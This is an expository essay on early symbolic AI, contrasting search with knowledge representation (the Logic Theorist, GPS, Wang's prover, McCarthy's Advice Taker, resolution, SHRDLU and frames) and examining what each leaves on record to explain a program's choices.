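# Search and knowledge representation in early symbolic AI, and what the split means for explaining what a system does

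## What search and knowledge representation are, and what it means to explain a program

In symbolic artificial intelligence, programs work on symbols that people can read, such as logical sentences, board positions and if-then rules. This approach dominated the field from the mid-1950s until the late 1980s and relied largely on two techniques, search and knowledge representation. Search means solving a problem by generating possible steps or answers and testing them until one meets the goal. Knowledge representation means stating a system's knowledge in a readable form, separately from the procedure that uses it. Researchers disagreed about which matters more. *Searching in a maze, in search of knowledge* (Cordeschi, 2006) traces how early work on games and puzzles gave way to programs built around knowledge of real-life problems.

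The choice also matters for explaining a program's answer, because a program that searches and one that applies rules can make the same move but leave very different evidence of why they made it.

### Problems, moves and trees

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) splits a problem into a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates for the test. Someone has a problem when the test is clear but the generator does not immediately produce a solution. In chess, one of the paper's examples, it is easy to check for checkmate and to list the legal moves, but nobody had a procedure that listed only winning moves.

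*State Spaces*, a section of a current AI textbook, gives a more exact definition. A search problem consists of a set of states, one of which is the start; the actions available in each state; a function that gives the state each action leads to; a goal test that returns true or false for any state; and a criterion for what counts as a good enough solution, such as the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The definition assumes that every action has one known result. This does not hold in two-player games, because the opponent picks every second move, so a solution has to cover every reply the opponent might make.

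The possible sequences of actions form a tree. The start is the root, each action is a branch, and each complete sequence ends at a leaf. If every state offers b actions, each step multiplies the number of sequences by b, so after d steps the tree has b^d leaves. This count is only approximate for real problems, where the number of choices varies and some sequences stop early. With b = 30, two steps give 900 leaves and four steps give 810,000. Searching one step deeper takes about 29 times as much work as searching all the earlier levels together.

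For chess, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took a typical position to have about 30 legal moves, so that one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. A machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years, a figure that Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, repeats from the original. (This is a large understatement. The division comes out near 10^106.)

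Cutting the choices at each step from 30 to 5 shrinks a four-step tree from 810,000 endings to 625. Newell and Simon reported that the chess programs of their day searched trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, mainly because they considered few moves at each point. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search in this way without guaranteeing success.

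Sometimes knowledge removes the branching. A program could solve AX + B = CX + D for X by generating numbers and substituting each one into the equation, or it could subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C. Newell and Simon counted the second method as search too, with a branching factor b of 1. They concluded that the amount of searching a program does is not a measure of its intelligence, since a program with enough knowledge goes straight to the goal and has to search only where it lacks that knowledge.

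### Stating what a system knows

*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) uses two small programs that print the colours of things to show the difference between containing knowledge and only behaving as if one did. The first program has a separate instruction for each object, such as printing "white" for snow and "green" for grass. The second has a list of statements (snow is white, vegetation is green, grass is made of vegetation), a general statement that a thing has the colour of what it is made of, and a short procedure that looks up or works out the answer. Both print "green" for grass, but only the second has a knowledge base (a stored collection of statements) and an inference engine (a general procedure that draws conclusions from them).

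Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, counted the separation of knowledge base from inference engine among the widely accepted principles of the field. The separation lets someone add canaries to the list without changing the procedure, or use the same list for another job, such as finding everything white. The program can also give a reason for its answer, namely that grass is a form of vegetation. However, Brachman and Levesque concede that specialised procedures with the knowledge built in almost always perform better.

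They also quote a stricter condition from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Smith. An outside observer must be able to read the stored structures as statements about the world, and the structures must also help cause the program's behaviour. A file of sensible sentences that the program never consults would meet only the first requirement.

Even a knowledge base that meets both halves is a stand-in for the world. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, argue that any such stand-in leaves things out, so a program that reasons broadly about the natural world will eventually reach false conclusions, however carefully it draws them. They also distinguish the inferences a representation permits from those it recommends. A representation usually permits far too many inferences to draw indiscriminately, so the program needs some indication of which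 to try. Control knowledge is knowledge of what to consider next, and in what order.

### One move, worked out both ways

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a line wins. Suppose X holds the top left and top middle squares, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn.

```
 X | X |
---+---+---
   | O |
---+---+---
   |   |
```

A search program generates O's six legal moves and X's five possible replies to each, 30 in all, and tests every resulting position for a completed line. After five of the six moves, X can win at once by taking the top right square. If O takes that square first, none of X's replies wins, so the program plays there. Its record lists 36 positions, six after O's move and 30 after X's, and five of them are wins for X.

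That list justifies the move because every alternative loses immediately, so top right cannot be worse. A sceptic can confirm this by checking each entry. The list does not show that O can avoid losing. Showing that requires searching to the end of the game, through at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders of filling the squares. With best play, the game is a draw. X must block O at the bottom left, O must block X at the middle left, and X must block O at the middle right, after which neither player can complete a line with the last two squares.

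The list contains no statement that X is threatening the top row. A reader infers the threat by noticing that the same reply keeps appearing. Anyone would notice this in 36 positions, but it is much less clear that anyone would in 810,000.

A rule-based program can choose the move with one rule: if the opponent has two marks in a line and the third square is empty, play in that square. The inference engine checks this condition against the eight lines on the board, finds that the top row matches, and plays top right. The record has a single entry, which gives the rule and the row it was applied to. Anyone who reads it learns the rule and can use it in the next game without a computer.

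But nothing in the entry shows that the idea is correct, and as it stands it is sometimes bad advice. Add an X in the bottom left and an O in the middle left:

```
 X | X |
---+---+---
 O | O |
---+---+---
 X |   |
```

X still threatens the top row, but O can now win by completing the middle row. A program with only the blocking rule plays top right, X blocks the middle row, and the game is drawn. The usual fix is an ordered list of rules, with "complete your own line if you can" placed above "block". A list of eight such rules is enough to play the game without ever losing. Showing that the rules never lose takes more than reading them. Someone has to construct a proof or check the rules against every way the opponent could play, which is feasible here because there are only 26,830 different ways to play the game, counting rotations and reflections as one.

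### Three questions about a program's answer

Someone who asks why a program made a move may want any of three kinds of explanation. A trace records the steps the program took to reach its result. A justification explains why a step or rule is correct, not just that the program used it. A strategic explanation explains why the program pursued one course before, or instead of, another.

Southwick illustrates the differences with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in a car. The trace is that the user reported a spluttering engine and a rule links spluttering to the filter. The strategic explanation is that the program had three engine subsystems to check and began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. The justification is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A mechanic could accept the trace as accurate and still think the rule was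 wrong, or accept the rule and wonder why the program had not first checked something easier to check.

The scheme is based on Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). Clancey tried to teach medical students from the rules of MYCIN, a program that gave advice on infections, and found that the reasons behind the rules and the strategy behind their order were largely missing. The answers for the noughts-and-crosses move are as follows.

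| Question | Search program | Rule program |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | Tried 6 moves and 30 replies, then took the only move that did not lose at once | Matched the blocking rule to the top row |
| Why is the move right? | The record contains a winning reply to each alternative | The record contains no reason; a person has to add that X would otherwise complete the row and that O has no win available |
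| Why this line and not another? | It tried the squares in whatever order the programmer fixed | The blocking rule stood above the others that applied |

Neither program explains strategy well. "The blocking rule came earlier in the list" is true, but a learner would want to hear that a threat to win next turn is more urgent than any longer plan. Whoever ordered the rules used that reasoning, but the program preserves only the resulting order.

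Justifications also vary in strength. A winning reply to every alternative is conclusive, but the reasons people attach to rules seldom are. Clancey himself came to claim less for these reasons. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he described them as after-the-fact accounts of a design that help others interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

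An answer to any of these questions can sound right and be false. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the result, and merely plausible if a listener would accept it whether or not it matches. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a game-playing program whose move can be described in two ways. One could say that the program believed its queen was in danger but still wanted to control the centre of the board, or that an evaluation procedure returned +7 for the position. They consider the description in terms of beliefs more useful, but warn that such talk can fool users into thinking that a system knows more than it does.

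Suppose a programmer gives the search program in the small game an extra routine that prints "I blocked your row" whenever its move falls in a row where X has two marks. In the original position, the sentence is true of the board and helpful, but it is unfaithful as an account of the choice because no part of the program that chose the move represented blocking. In the position with the extra X and O, a program that worked by blocking would play top right, but the search program plays middle right and wins, which shows that the explanation is unfaithful. This test requires a case where the explanation and the real process lead to different moves, and such cases may be hard to find in a larger system.

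Southwick also worries that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes to measure an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. This test would catch explanations that are only soothing, but not every unfaithful one, since an unfaithful explanation such as "I blocked your row" still gives an opponent plenty to argue with.

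### Proof without an idea, and an idea without proof

The example suggests that, in general, a search record can show that an answer is right without giving anyone an idea they can grasp, and that a stated rule provides such an idea but doesn't show that it is right. An example with only nine squares is far too small to establish this, and there are reasons to doubt both claims.

Many search records don't prove that the program's answer is right. Chess programs usually stop long before the end of the game and score the position they have reached, using measures that Newell and Simon called approximate and often erroneous. The record then shows that a move scored best, but the move may not be the best one. Even an exhaustive search proves its answer only for the problem as somebody wrote it down. The point that Davis and his co-authors make about imperfect stand-ins applies to a set of states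 as much as to a set of sentences.

School algebra looks like a counterexample to this division. The three steps that solve AX + B = CX + D are short enough to grasp, and each one leaves the solution unchanged (provided that A and C differ), so the same few lines give both the idea and the proof. Perhaps the proposition holds only where no such rules exist.

In practice, every working system mixes the two techniques. The search program for noughts and crosses depends on a statement of which moves are legal and what counts as a line, and the rule program searches eight lines to find one that fits. Inference can also require trying possibilities, as a puzzle from Brachman and Levesque shows. Three blocks stand in a stack, the top one green and the bottom one not green. The question is whether a green block sits directly on one that is not green. The knowledge base does not include the colour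 of the middle block, so the proof tries both cases. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom one, which is not green. If the middle block is not green, the green top block sits on it. The answer is yes either way, but the proof does not show which pair of blocks meets the condition.

*Where Search Should Fit in an AI System*, a university course slide, recommends replacing search with knowledge when possible and falling back on search when knowledge is insufficient. How far designers could follow this advice depended on the subject. Newell observed in a foreword that DENDRAL, an early program for chemists, centered on a heuristic search through all the isomers, the different ways of joining the same atoms into a molecule. MYCIN searched too, but so little that he thought one could view it purely as a body of knowledge.

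## Programs that solve problems by search, 1955–1965

Newell and Simon later wrote that during the first decade of AI research, studying problem solving meant almost the same thing as studying search. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, which they began with Cliff Shaw in 1955, searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logical axioms. The three men wanted both proofs and a theory of how people solve problems, and they used the record of the program's search as evidence for that theory.

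### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

The theorems are about sentences, written p, q and r, and longer sentences built from them with "not", "or" and "implies". Each line of a proof is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a statement that follows from previous lines by a rule of logic. The rules determine which steps are legal but not which ones lead to the theorem. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) judged that a computer trying legal steps by trial and error would nearly always run out of time or memory before it had tried all the possibilities.

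The Logic Theorist therefore started from the theorem it had to prove and worked back towards something it already had. It tried four methods, in this order:

- **Substitution.** Take a known theorem, replace its letters with other expressions, and see whether the result is the target.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and make A the new problem.
- **Forward chaining.** To prove "a implies c", find a known "a implies b" and make "b implies c" the new problem.
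- **Backward chaining.** To prove "a implies c", find a known "b implies c" and make "a implies b" the new problem.

Only substitution can finish a proof. The other methods replace the current problem with a new one, which the program adds to a list and tries to solve in the same way.

To prove "p implies p", the program first tries substitution, which fails because it finds no similar theorem to work on. It then tries detachment and finds a theorem that it rewrites as "p implies (p implies p)". This would complete the proof if p could be proved on its own, but it can't, since p stands for any sentence, true or false. Finally, forward chaining finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves only "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom.

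The program kept its search small by testing for similarity. It described each expression by counting its levels, its different letters and the places those letters filled. It tried substitutions only in theorems whose description matched the target's, which was about a tenth of them.

None of this requires a computer, and a person can carry out every step of a procedure without seeing why it works. Simon recalled an early trial in which people played the program's components. They proved the theorems they were given, but Simon thought them no more responsible for the result than the slave boy whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem in Plato's *Meno*.

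In the main experiment, Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order. Once the program had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in under a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes.

The results depended heavily on which axioms and theorems the program had stored. With the earlier theorems available, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms it failed, and with the axioms and one helpful theorem it took fifteen minutes. But a larger store could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems and about 15 with just the axioms and Theorem 2.16, because the extra theorems led to so many dead ends. Adding knowledge adds branches to a search unless the program can tell which piece to use.

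### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were methods for logic. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which appeared in about 1957, was an attempt to separate the general part of problem solving from the details of any one subject. Its central technique was means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Choose an operator (a permitted way of changing the state) that reduces this kind of difference.
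3. If the operator applies, use it and start again from the new state.
4. If it does not apply, set a subgoal of reaching a state where it does, and treat the subgoal in the same way.

In a lecture published in 1976, Newell and Simon solved AX + B = CX + D directly. The goal is an equation of the form X = E, where E contains no X.

| Present equation | Difference from the goal | Operator |
|---|---|---|
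| AX + B = CX + D | CX is on the right | Subtract CX from both sides and collect terms |
| (A − C)X + B = D | B is on the left | Subtract B from both sides |
| (A − C)X = D − B | X has a coefficient | Divide both sides by A − C |
| X = (D − B)/(A − C) | None | Stop |

The program chooses each change using a rule and the differences that remain. The rule is the same for every equation of this type and allows only changes that preserve the solution. The remaining differences vary from step to step.

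This run never needs a subgoal. Suppose, though, that the program takes up the coefficient first, and that its division operator accepts only equations of the form kX = E. An illustrative trace would look like this:

```
Goal 1: turn AX + B = CX + D into the form X = E
  Goal 2: remove the coefficient of X
    Try: divide by the coefficient
    Does not apply: equation is not of the form kX = E
    Goal 3: reach the form kX = E
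      Subtract CX     gives  (A - C)X + B = D
      Subtract B      gives  (A - C)X = D - B
    Divide by A - C   gives  X = (D - B)/(A - C)
```

Anyone can see what the program did and, up to a point, why it did that and not something else. It subtracted CX to reach the form kX = E, which would let it divide. The list of positions from the noughts-and-crosses search contained no such reasons. But this kind of strategic explanation is limited. The program took up the coefficient before the stray CX only because the programmer had ranked the differences that way.

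### Traces and thinking aloud

Newell and colleagues could have the Logic Theorist print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including failures, in as much detail as they liked. They compared the printout to what psychologists call a protocol, a transcript of a person thinking aloud while working on a problem. They distinguished thinking aloud from introspection, where people theorise about their own minds. Thinking aloud is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and researchers still have to infer the thinking behind it. With the program, Newell and colleagues could determine exactly how each printed line corresponded to the internal process, so they could check the trace for faithfulness in a way they couldn't check a person's protocol.

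An accurate trace can still mislead if it leaves out too much detail. How much trial and error an observer saw in the Logic Theorist depended on how much of the record the program printed. A printout without the failed attempts would make the same run look like sudden insight.

The trace mattered to psychology because of what Newell and colleagues meant by an explanation. On their view, a program explains a piece of behaviour if running it generates that behaviour. This was a claim about the processing of information, and they did not suggest that neurons resemble circuits. A strict test would have the program predict which problems a person solves and how long each takes relative to the others. In 1958 they settled for a looser one, since the available data on people were only qualitative. They counted these likenesses:

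- The program succeeded on real theorems.
- It did better with hints and with a helpful order of problems.
- It stuck to one method and overlooked theorems suited to another, an effect that psychologists call "set".
- It reached some solutions by an apparent insight, used simple concepts to classify expressions, and broke problems into subproblems.

This is fairly weak evidence, because many programs that nobody would call models of the mind would show some of the same features. Newell and colleagues themselves described "set" as an unintended by-product of building an efficient program. They said they built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, not to fit human data, and did not expect every detail of it to correspond to something in people.

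GPS came closer to the strict test. Newell and Simon took many of the ideas for its mechanisms from protocols. They then compared the goals the person and the program took up and the operators they tried at each stage of the work, and revised the program where they differed. Agreement at this level is much less likely to occur by chance. But a program revised to match a protocol will naturally agree with that protocol, so it needs to be tested against a new person or a new problem.

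Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that researchers came to see the mind as a computer because they were already using computers in their work. If so, some of the resemblance they saw may have come from their familiarity with the tool, though the theory could still be true.

### Wang's objection

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that did far better on the same theorems. Wang reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that it proved over 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, and that most of that time was spent reading input and printing.

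| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems | Proved 38 | Proved all 52 in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |

Wang used a different computer, but the larger difference was the method. His program also works backwards from the theorem. It writes the assumptions to the left of an arrow and the conclusions, at least one of which must hold, to the right. It then removes the first "not", "or", "implies" or other connective by a fixed rule, leaving one or two simpler lines that together are equivalent to the old one. Once no connectives remain, a line is valid if the same letter stands on both sides. Theorem 2.45 states that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P":

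```
not (P or Q)  ->  not P
              ->  not P, (P or Q)
           P  ->  (P or Q)
           P  ->  P, Q            valid: P is on both sides
```

No step is a guess, so the program never has to backtrack. If a final line fails the test, it provides a counterexample. The Logic Theorist's failures were much less informative, since running out of time or memory does not show that a formula is unprovable.

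Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by comparing them with an exhaustive algorithm that would have needed thousands of years to prove Theorem 2.45. Wang thought it unfair to use such an inefficient algorithm, and wrote that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". His own program proved the theorem in under a quarter of a second of computing.

Wang expected the reply that the two approaches were too different to compare. In the online discussion *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, the logician Martin Davis (2011) noted that Wang's program took in only the statements of the theorems and did not attempt proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style. Pratt (2011) developed the reply in the same discussion, arguing that Wang wanted a good way for anyone, human or machine, to find proofs and could choose whatever axioms suited him, whereas Newell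 and Simon wanted to model how people might reason from axioms they had been given. For Pratt, a fair critic of Newell and Simon would have to ask whether people reason by heuristics at all and, if so, whether those heuristics are anything like the Logic Theorist's.

They had this aim before Wang criticized their work. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) had already likened the program's heuristics to those observed in people, and the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) dates Newell's work on simulating the mind to the autumn of 1955. Still, the reply fits GPS better than the Logic Theorist, because the Logic Theorist's designers said they built it to prove theorems.

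Newell and colleagues had considered the warning that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They answered, in part, that nobody had specified another mechanism that could prove theorems in logic in a reasonable time. Within months, Wang had one. Because the Logic Theorist was no longer the only known mechanism that could do this, the case for it as a model of people had to rest on evidence about people.

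Another theorem in the dispute shows that a proof may do little to help its reader understand the result. The theorem states that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p holds or q implies r. Whitehead and Russell proved it in six steps, which Pratt calls arguably obscure. The Logic Theorist found its own proof, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper that presented it. Pratt proves the theorem by taking two cases. If p is true, the conclusion holds at once. If p is false, both halves of the theorem reduce to "q implies r". This proof is complete and the easiest to understand, but it relies on the meanings of "true" and "false", whereas the Logic Theorist had to work from the axioms.

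Wang's advantage was greatest where logic supplies a procedure that always finishes. No such procedure exists for the whole of predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", and he was content to leave heuristics until he reached problems of that kind. The predicate-logic theorems in *Principia* turned out to be easy, and another of his programs proved about 85% of them in an hour. Newell and Simon later observed that theorem-proving programs in the logicians' tradition kept producing search trees too large to search until their designers also began to consider selective heuristics.

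### The heuristic search hypothesis

By the time of their lecture, Newell and Simon had twenty years of such programs to generalise from. They used the term "physical symbol system" for anything that stores symbols and has processes for changing them, including people and computers. Their heuristic search hypothesis holds that such a system represents solutions as structures of symbols and shows its intelligence in solving problems by search, generating structures and altering them step by step until one is a solution.

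The reasoning is that a system able to do only a little at a time has to try some possibilities before others, so a good solver tends to reach real solutions early. Intelligence in such a system consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". Wise choices are possible only if the problem has some pattern to exploit. If solutions were scattered at random, one solver could do better than another only by luck.

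Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, comparable to the doctrine that living things consist of cells. But it is hard to see what evidence would count against it, because if even the algebra example is search, so is nearly any step-by-step method. The claim about choosing well is more informative.

Newell and Simon's main example of selective search was chess, where a program examined a million branches and a grandmaster only a hundred. Over four moves, that is about 32 options per position for the program and about three for the grandmaster. Masters can ignore the rest because they remember patterns, each linked to suitable actions. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play requires something like 50,000 of these patterns, so their best example of choosing well depends largely on knowledge. They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising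 route to good chess, but later chess machines showed otherwise.

Sometimes describing a problem differently reduces the search most. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. A program could try every arrangement, and the record of its search would prove that none works. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the dominoes cannot cover the board. This argument also explains why the covering is impossible, which the record of an exhaustive search does not. Newell and Simon could not say how a program would come up with the colouring, but they suspected that it would take another search, through possible representations.

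### What the traces left out

A trace of the Logic Theorist listed the theorems the program tried but did not show why the similarity test should be expected to pick useful ones. Newell and colleagues explained in their paper that an expression that looks like the target is likely to be useful for proving it, a basis they called purely pragmatic. The program contained only the instructions for counting letters and levels. Similarly, the rule that every change must preserve the solution is built into the algebra program's generator but missing from its trace, so a reader who doesn't know why one may subtract CX from both sides won't learn why by reading it.

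A trace also could not show what the program would have found on the paths it never took. The similarity test ruled out about nine theorems in ten, and one of those might have led to a shorter proof, or to a proof of one of the 14 theorems the program failed to prove. This doesn't affect whether a finished proof is correct, since anyone can check its steps. It matters more in chess, because the best move may be among those the program discarded.

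Alpha-beta, a pruning procedure that chess programs used from about 1958, abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is no better than a move already examined. This is safe because the remaining replies could not change the program's choice. A generator that proposed only "plausible" moves could leave out a move that the program would otherwise have chosen, and anyone who wanted to know why it had left out a particular move had to study the code or ask the programmer. In 1958, John McCarthy had proposed that programs should store knowledge as sentences, which people could read and change separately.

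## Writing knowledge down separately from the program, 1958–1975

Changing what a program did usually meant rewriting part of it, which required understanding how the rest worked. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described a program called the Advice Taker that people could improve just by telling it things. It would store what they told it as sentences in a logical notation, deduce further sentences from them, and act whenever it deduced an instruction. When McCarthy presented the design at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, there was no working program.

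### The journey to the airport

McCarthy's example is a person who is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Here is a shortened version in English, with the lines that each deduction uses in brackets:

```
Given
 1. I am at my desk. The desk and the car are at home.
 2. Home and the airport are in the county.
 3. If x is at (or in) y, and y is at (or in) z, then x is in z.
 4. I can walk between any two places at home.
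 5. From a car in the county, I can drive anywhere in the county.
 6. After I go to a place, I am there.
 7. I want to be at the airport.
 8. If a plan leads from here to what I want, do its first step.
```

Deduced
 9. I can walk from the desk to the car.              (1, 4)
10. From the car, I can drive to the airport.         (1, 2, 3, 5)
11. Walking, then driving, gets me to the airport.    (6, 9, 10)
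12. Do this: walk to the car.                         (7, 8, 11)
```

The deduction is also a trace of the program's reasoning, and anyone can check each line against the lines it cites. Someone who wants the program to consider buses can add a sentence about the bus to the airport without knowing how the program makes its deductions.

Telling the program new facts cannot always correct it, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If someone adds that the car has a flat battery, line 12 still follows, and the program will keep sending its owner to the car until somebody rewrites line 5.

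At Teddington, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in *Discussion of the Paper* that McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He denied that the conclusion followed in any serious sense, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller could cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He was formally right, because line 8 permits the conclusion. But line 8 permits any plan that works, so the record contains nothing about taxis and can't explain why the program chose the car instead.

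Bar-Hillel also objected to line 3. He took "at" to mean roughly "right next to", in which case the rule would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy had meant the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it. So even an expert had misread a sentence designed for people to read. The word "at" suggests its everyday meaning, but in the program it means only what the rules allow.

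His main objection was that a program with millions of stored facts would have to pick out the few relevant ones, and he did not believe that any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had left that question for another paper, but he did explain why he preferred general rules to long lists. For a thousand places, a separate sentence for every pair that one can drive between would take nearly half a million sentences. Line 5 replaces them all, which saves storage but requires more searching, because the program has to work out each journey.

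### What to represent and how to find the answer

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the AI problem into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution follows from the stated facts, and the heuristic part is to find that solution. One epistemological question is whether lines 1 to 8 are enough to produce a plan, while a heuristic question is how a program that also stores a million other sentences would arrive at lines 9 to 12.

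In McCarthy's later lecture *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the epistemological part covers what facts an observer can obtain, how a computer can represent them and which conclusions are legitimate, while the heuristic part covers searching and pattern matching. Under this division, justifying a conclusion is an epistemological matter, and explaining the system's strategy is a heuristic one.

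The 1969 paper also set out the situation calculus, a notation for describing change. Each fact holds in a particular situation, and an action leads from one situation to the next. For example, driving to the airport leads from a situation in which the car is at home to one in which it is at the airport. If there is also a desk at home, the rule for driving does not cover it, so the program cannot deduce that the desk is still there after the drive. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. With 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, a programmer might have to write up to 1,000 statements, each specifying that one action leaves one kind of fact unchanged. A proof may need several of these statements, although no one explaining the plan would think to mention them.

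### Resolution, and why it bogged down

A uniform proof procedure uses the same method whatever the subject. The best known is resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of them true. To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's denial to the known facts and looks for a contradiction.

```
1. x is not at home, OR I can walk to x.
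2. The car is at home.
3. I cannot walk to the car.         (denial of the goal)

4. I can walk to the car.            (1 and 2, with x = the car)
5. Contradiction.                    (3 and 4)
```

Clause 1 means "if x is at home, I can walk to x". Each step takes two clauses, one of which asserts something the other denies. It removes the conflicting pair and joins whatever is left. Finding the value of x that makes the two clauses conflict is called unification. A systematic resolution program will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows from the facts, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't.

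Resolution can take a very long time to find a proof. Suppose the program also stores the fact that the kettle and fifty other objects are at home. It can now prove that one can walk to each of them, and the resolution rule doesn't direct it to the car. The rule about places within places is worse, because it combines with itself to produce rules about chains of three places, then four, and so on. Every new clause can be used in further steps. Researchers found ways to exclude some of this work, for instance by requiring every step to depend on the denied goal. That excludes the steps about the kettle, but it restricts the form of the proof and contains no knowledge about travel.

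Most systems of this kind in the early 1970s worked with fewer than a hundred facts. Minsky and Papert (1971) reported in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that a typical theorem prover did a presentable job on a small, carefully prepared set of facts but slowed to "an exponential stop" as the restrictions were removed. Such programs failed on advanced theorems when they had too little knowledge, but giving them too much made them fail on easy questions. Extra theorems had slowed the Logic Theorist in the same way.

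Minsky and Papert contrasted a "power" strategy of better general methods with a "knowledge" strategy. More important for explanation, they also distinguished the knowledge that appears in a proof from the knowledge used to find it, and both of these from the knowledge a reader needs to understand the proof and use it elsewhere. For example, a mathematician who wants the volume of an odd shape may begin by turning it into an easier one. That idea can be crucial to finding the answer but not appear in the finished proof.

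Their example of the third kind is an engineer who analyses a machine as if it had perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance at a certain frequency. The engineer keeps the result because experience with such models suggests that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency, which the engineer can then examine using a second model with damping. The first set of equations doesn't include this interpretation or the instruction to build a second model.

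A resolution proof consists entirely of readable statements, but a reader can confirm every step and still not see what made the proof work. This complicates the idea that readable statements help a person understand a result while search records only prove it.

### Statements or procedures

The problems with uniform methods led to a dispute over whether knowledge should be declarative, written as statements of what is true, or procedural, written as programs that specify what to do with a fact.

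Supporters of declarative representation could point out that one statement has many uses. "If x is at home, I can walk to x" lets a program conclude that it can walk to the car if the car is at home. It also lets a program that can't walk to the car conclude that the car isn't at home. A procedure such as "to show that I can walk to x, show that x is at home" supports only the first conclusion. The second needs another procedure, and somebody has to remember to change both if the fact changes. A person can also read and dispute a statement without knowing which programs use it, as Bar-Hillel had done with line 3.

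The procedural side held that a problem solver needed both facts and instructions for using them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert wrote that a linguist may be satisfied to state a rule of grammar, but an AI researcher also has to fit the rule into a system that understands sentences in a reasonable time. They thought a decade of experience had shown that uniform search was hopelessly inefficient for complex problems that involve a lot of knowledge.

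The most impressive procedural program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It held typed conversations in English about toy blocks on a simulated table, and moved them with a simulated arm. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explains how its programs for grammar, meaning and reasoning called on one another while a sentence was still being parsed. Given the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the grammar program first proposes "the blue pyramid on the block" as the thing to move. SHRDLU checks the table, finds no such pyramid, and instead takes "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination. A system that finished parsing before it checked the table would have had to keep both readings until then.

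A procedure can also explain a fact about language. English speakers can turn "I saw Ed with Steve" into "Whom did you see Ed with?", but they can't turn "I saw Ed and Steve" into "Whom did you see Ed and?" In SHRDLU, the word "and" starts a small program that looks for another item like the one it has just found. In the second question nothing follows "and", so the program has nothing to work on. Winograd offered this as "a sort of explanation" of the difference. The explanation is neat, but it doesn't establish that people process "and" the same way.

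The two sides differed less in practice than in argument. SHRDLU stored the colours and positions of its blocks as plain statements and could also accept new information. In one conversation, the user says that he owns every block that isn't red but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU turns this into new procedures for deciding what he owns. When he asks whether he owns the box, SHRDLU answers no, because the box contains a pyramid and the program treats containing as a kind of supporting. Within this small world, a procedural system was doing what McCarthy had wanted from the Advice Taker. If-then rules, which the medical program MYCIN soon used, offered another compromise, since a person can read each rule as either a statement or an instruction.

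### Frames and default values

In 1974 Marvin Minsky proposed frames as a way to organise everyday knowledge in larger pieces. A frame describes a typical object or event by means of slots. Each slot has conditions on what may fill it and often a default value, which the program assumes until it learns otherwise. Goldstein and Papert discuss a frame for the verb "tickle", which might look like this:

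| Slot | What may fill it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The person who does the tickling | None |
| Patient | The person on the receiving end | None |
| Instrument | Something suitable for tickling | A feather |

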